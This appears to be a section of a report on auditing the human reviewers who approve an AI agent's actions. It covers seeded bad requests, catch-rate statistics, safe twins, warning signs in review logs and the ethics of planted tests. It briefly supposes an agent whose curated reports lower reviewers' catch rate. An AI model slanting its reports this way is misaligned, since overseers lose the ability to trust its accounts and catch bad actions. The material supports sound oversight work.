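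### Measuring the catch rate

Seeded tests place known bad actions among real requests to measure how often reviewers catch them, which ordinary approvals don't show. To test a decision about freeing disk space, an auditor could put some invented customer logs in a folder of build output, then send a request to delete the folder through the normal prompt. The approve button would record the decision without deleting anything.

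Small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. If reviewers catch 4 of 30 seeded actions, the observed catch rate is 13%, but the 95% interval runs from about 5% to 30%. This comes from the Wilson formula, which works better for small samples than the usual approximation:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed catch rate, *n* is the number of seeded actions and *z* is 1.96. Catching 40 of 300 would narrow the interval to 10–18%.

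Reviewers who get a perfect score may also still miss a substantial share of bad actions. Reviewers who miss 10% of bad actions would catch all 30 test actions about 4% of the time (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04). As a rule of thumb, zero misses in *n* tests is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3/*n*, which is 10% for 30 tests. The uncertainty is larger if a few reviewers each receive many of the tests, because one person's decisions tend to be similar.

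The auditor should also record false alarms, and a good way to do this is with safe twins, which Wu, Chen and colleagues used for Caper. Each seeded folder with logs would have a similar twin without them. A reviewer who refuses 20 of 30 bad requests but only 2 of 30 safe twins can tell them apart, while one who refuses 20 of each is probably reluctant to approve any deletion.

Measuring the effect of curated reports takes far more tests, because the auditor has to compare the agent's own report with a neutral one. If the catch rate is 70% with the neutral report and 50% with the agent's, the auditor needs about 90 seeded actions with each type of report for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At one seeded action a day, that would take about 180 working days, or nine months, so a company may need to combine results from several teams.

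Seeded tests also make bad actions more common, and people tend to catch a larger share of something when it appears more often. This may improve the review, but it means the measured catch rate could be higher than it would be without the tests.

### Warning signs between tests

Ordinary records can reveal a possible problem sooner than a seeded test can. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking how long reviews take, how often reviewers disagree with the agent, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. They present no data on how well these signs predict misses, and each can have an innocent explanation.

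| Sign | Innocent explanation | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions take only a second or two | The action is familiar and easy to undo | See whether the reviewer opened the evidence for irreversible actions |
| Review time doesn't rise with the size of the change | Summaries have improved | Seed errors in large and small changes |
| Approvals follow the agent's stated confidence | The agent's confidence is accurate | Seed bad actions with high and low stated confidence |
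| Refusals vanish as the number of prompts grows | Later requests are safer | Seed bad actions at random points in the day |
| Reviewers stop asking for evidence | The prompt already includes it | Remove a key fact from a seeded request |

The time below which an approval counts as suspiciously fast should depend on the task. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers took a median of 16 seconds with the shortest prompt, so a two-second approval of an irreversible deletion deserves a closer look. But if the company sets a minimum time, reviewers may just wait before clicking, which would make the records look better even though nobody is checking more carefully.

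### Do seeded tests do more harm than good?

Reviewers may resent a company that plants mistakes to see whether they notice. Mitchell and colleagues recommend these seeded tests but acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge performance. They also warn of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people treat it as a target.

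A company can reduce reviewers' resentment of tests by telling them in advance that it runs tests, explaining each one soon afterwards and keeping individual results out of pay and promotion decisions. The announcement may make reviewers more alert, but that is not much of a problem if the tests continue. A secret programme would be harder to defend once discovered, and reviewers might then dismiss a real danger as another test.

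A more serious threat to the measurement is that reviewers may learn to recognize the tests. If every seeded request involves customer logs, they may look only for customer logs. Auditors should base tests on varied real incidents, send them through the same agent and prompt as ordinary requests, and retire each one after use. They can also ask reviewers to mark requests they suspect are tests. If reviewers mark seeded requests much more often than real ones, the catch rate probably overstates how well they catch real problems.

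Auditing past approvals avoids deceiving reviewers, but it can't replace seeded tests when bad actions are rare. Suppose one request in 500 is dangerous and an auditor examines 60 random approvals. Even if the reviewer approved everything without reading it, the sample would have an 89% chance of containing nothing dangerous (0.998^60 ≈ 0.89).
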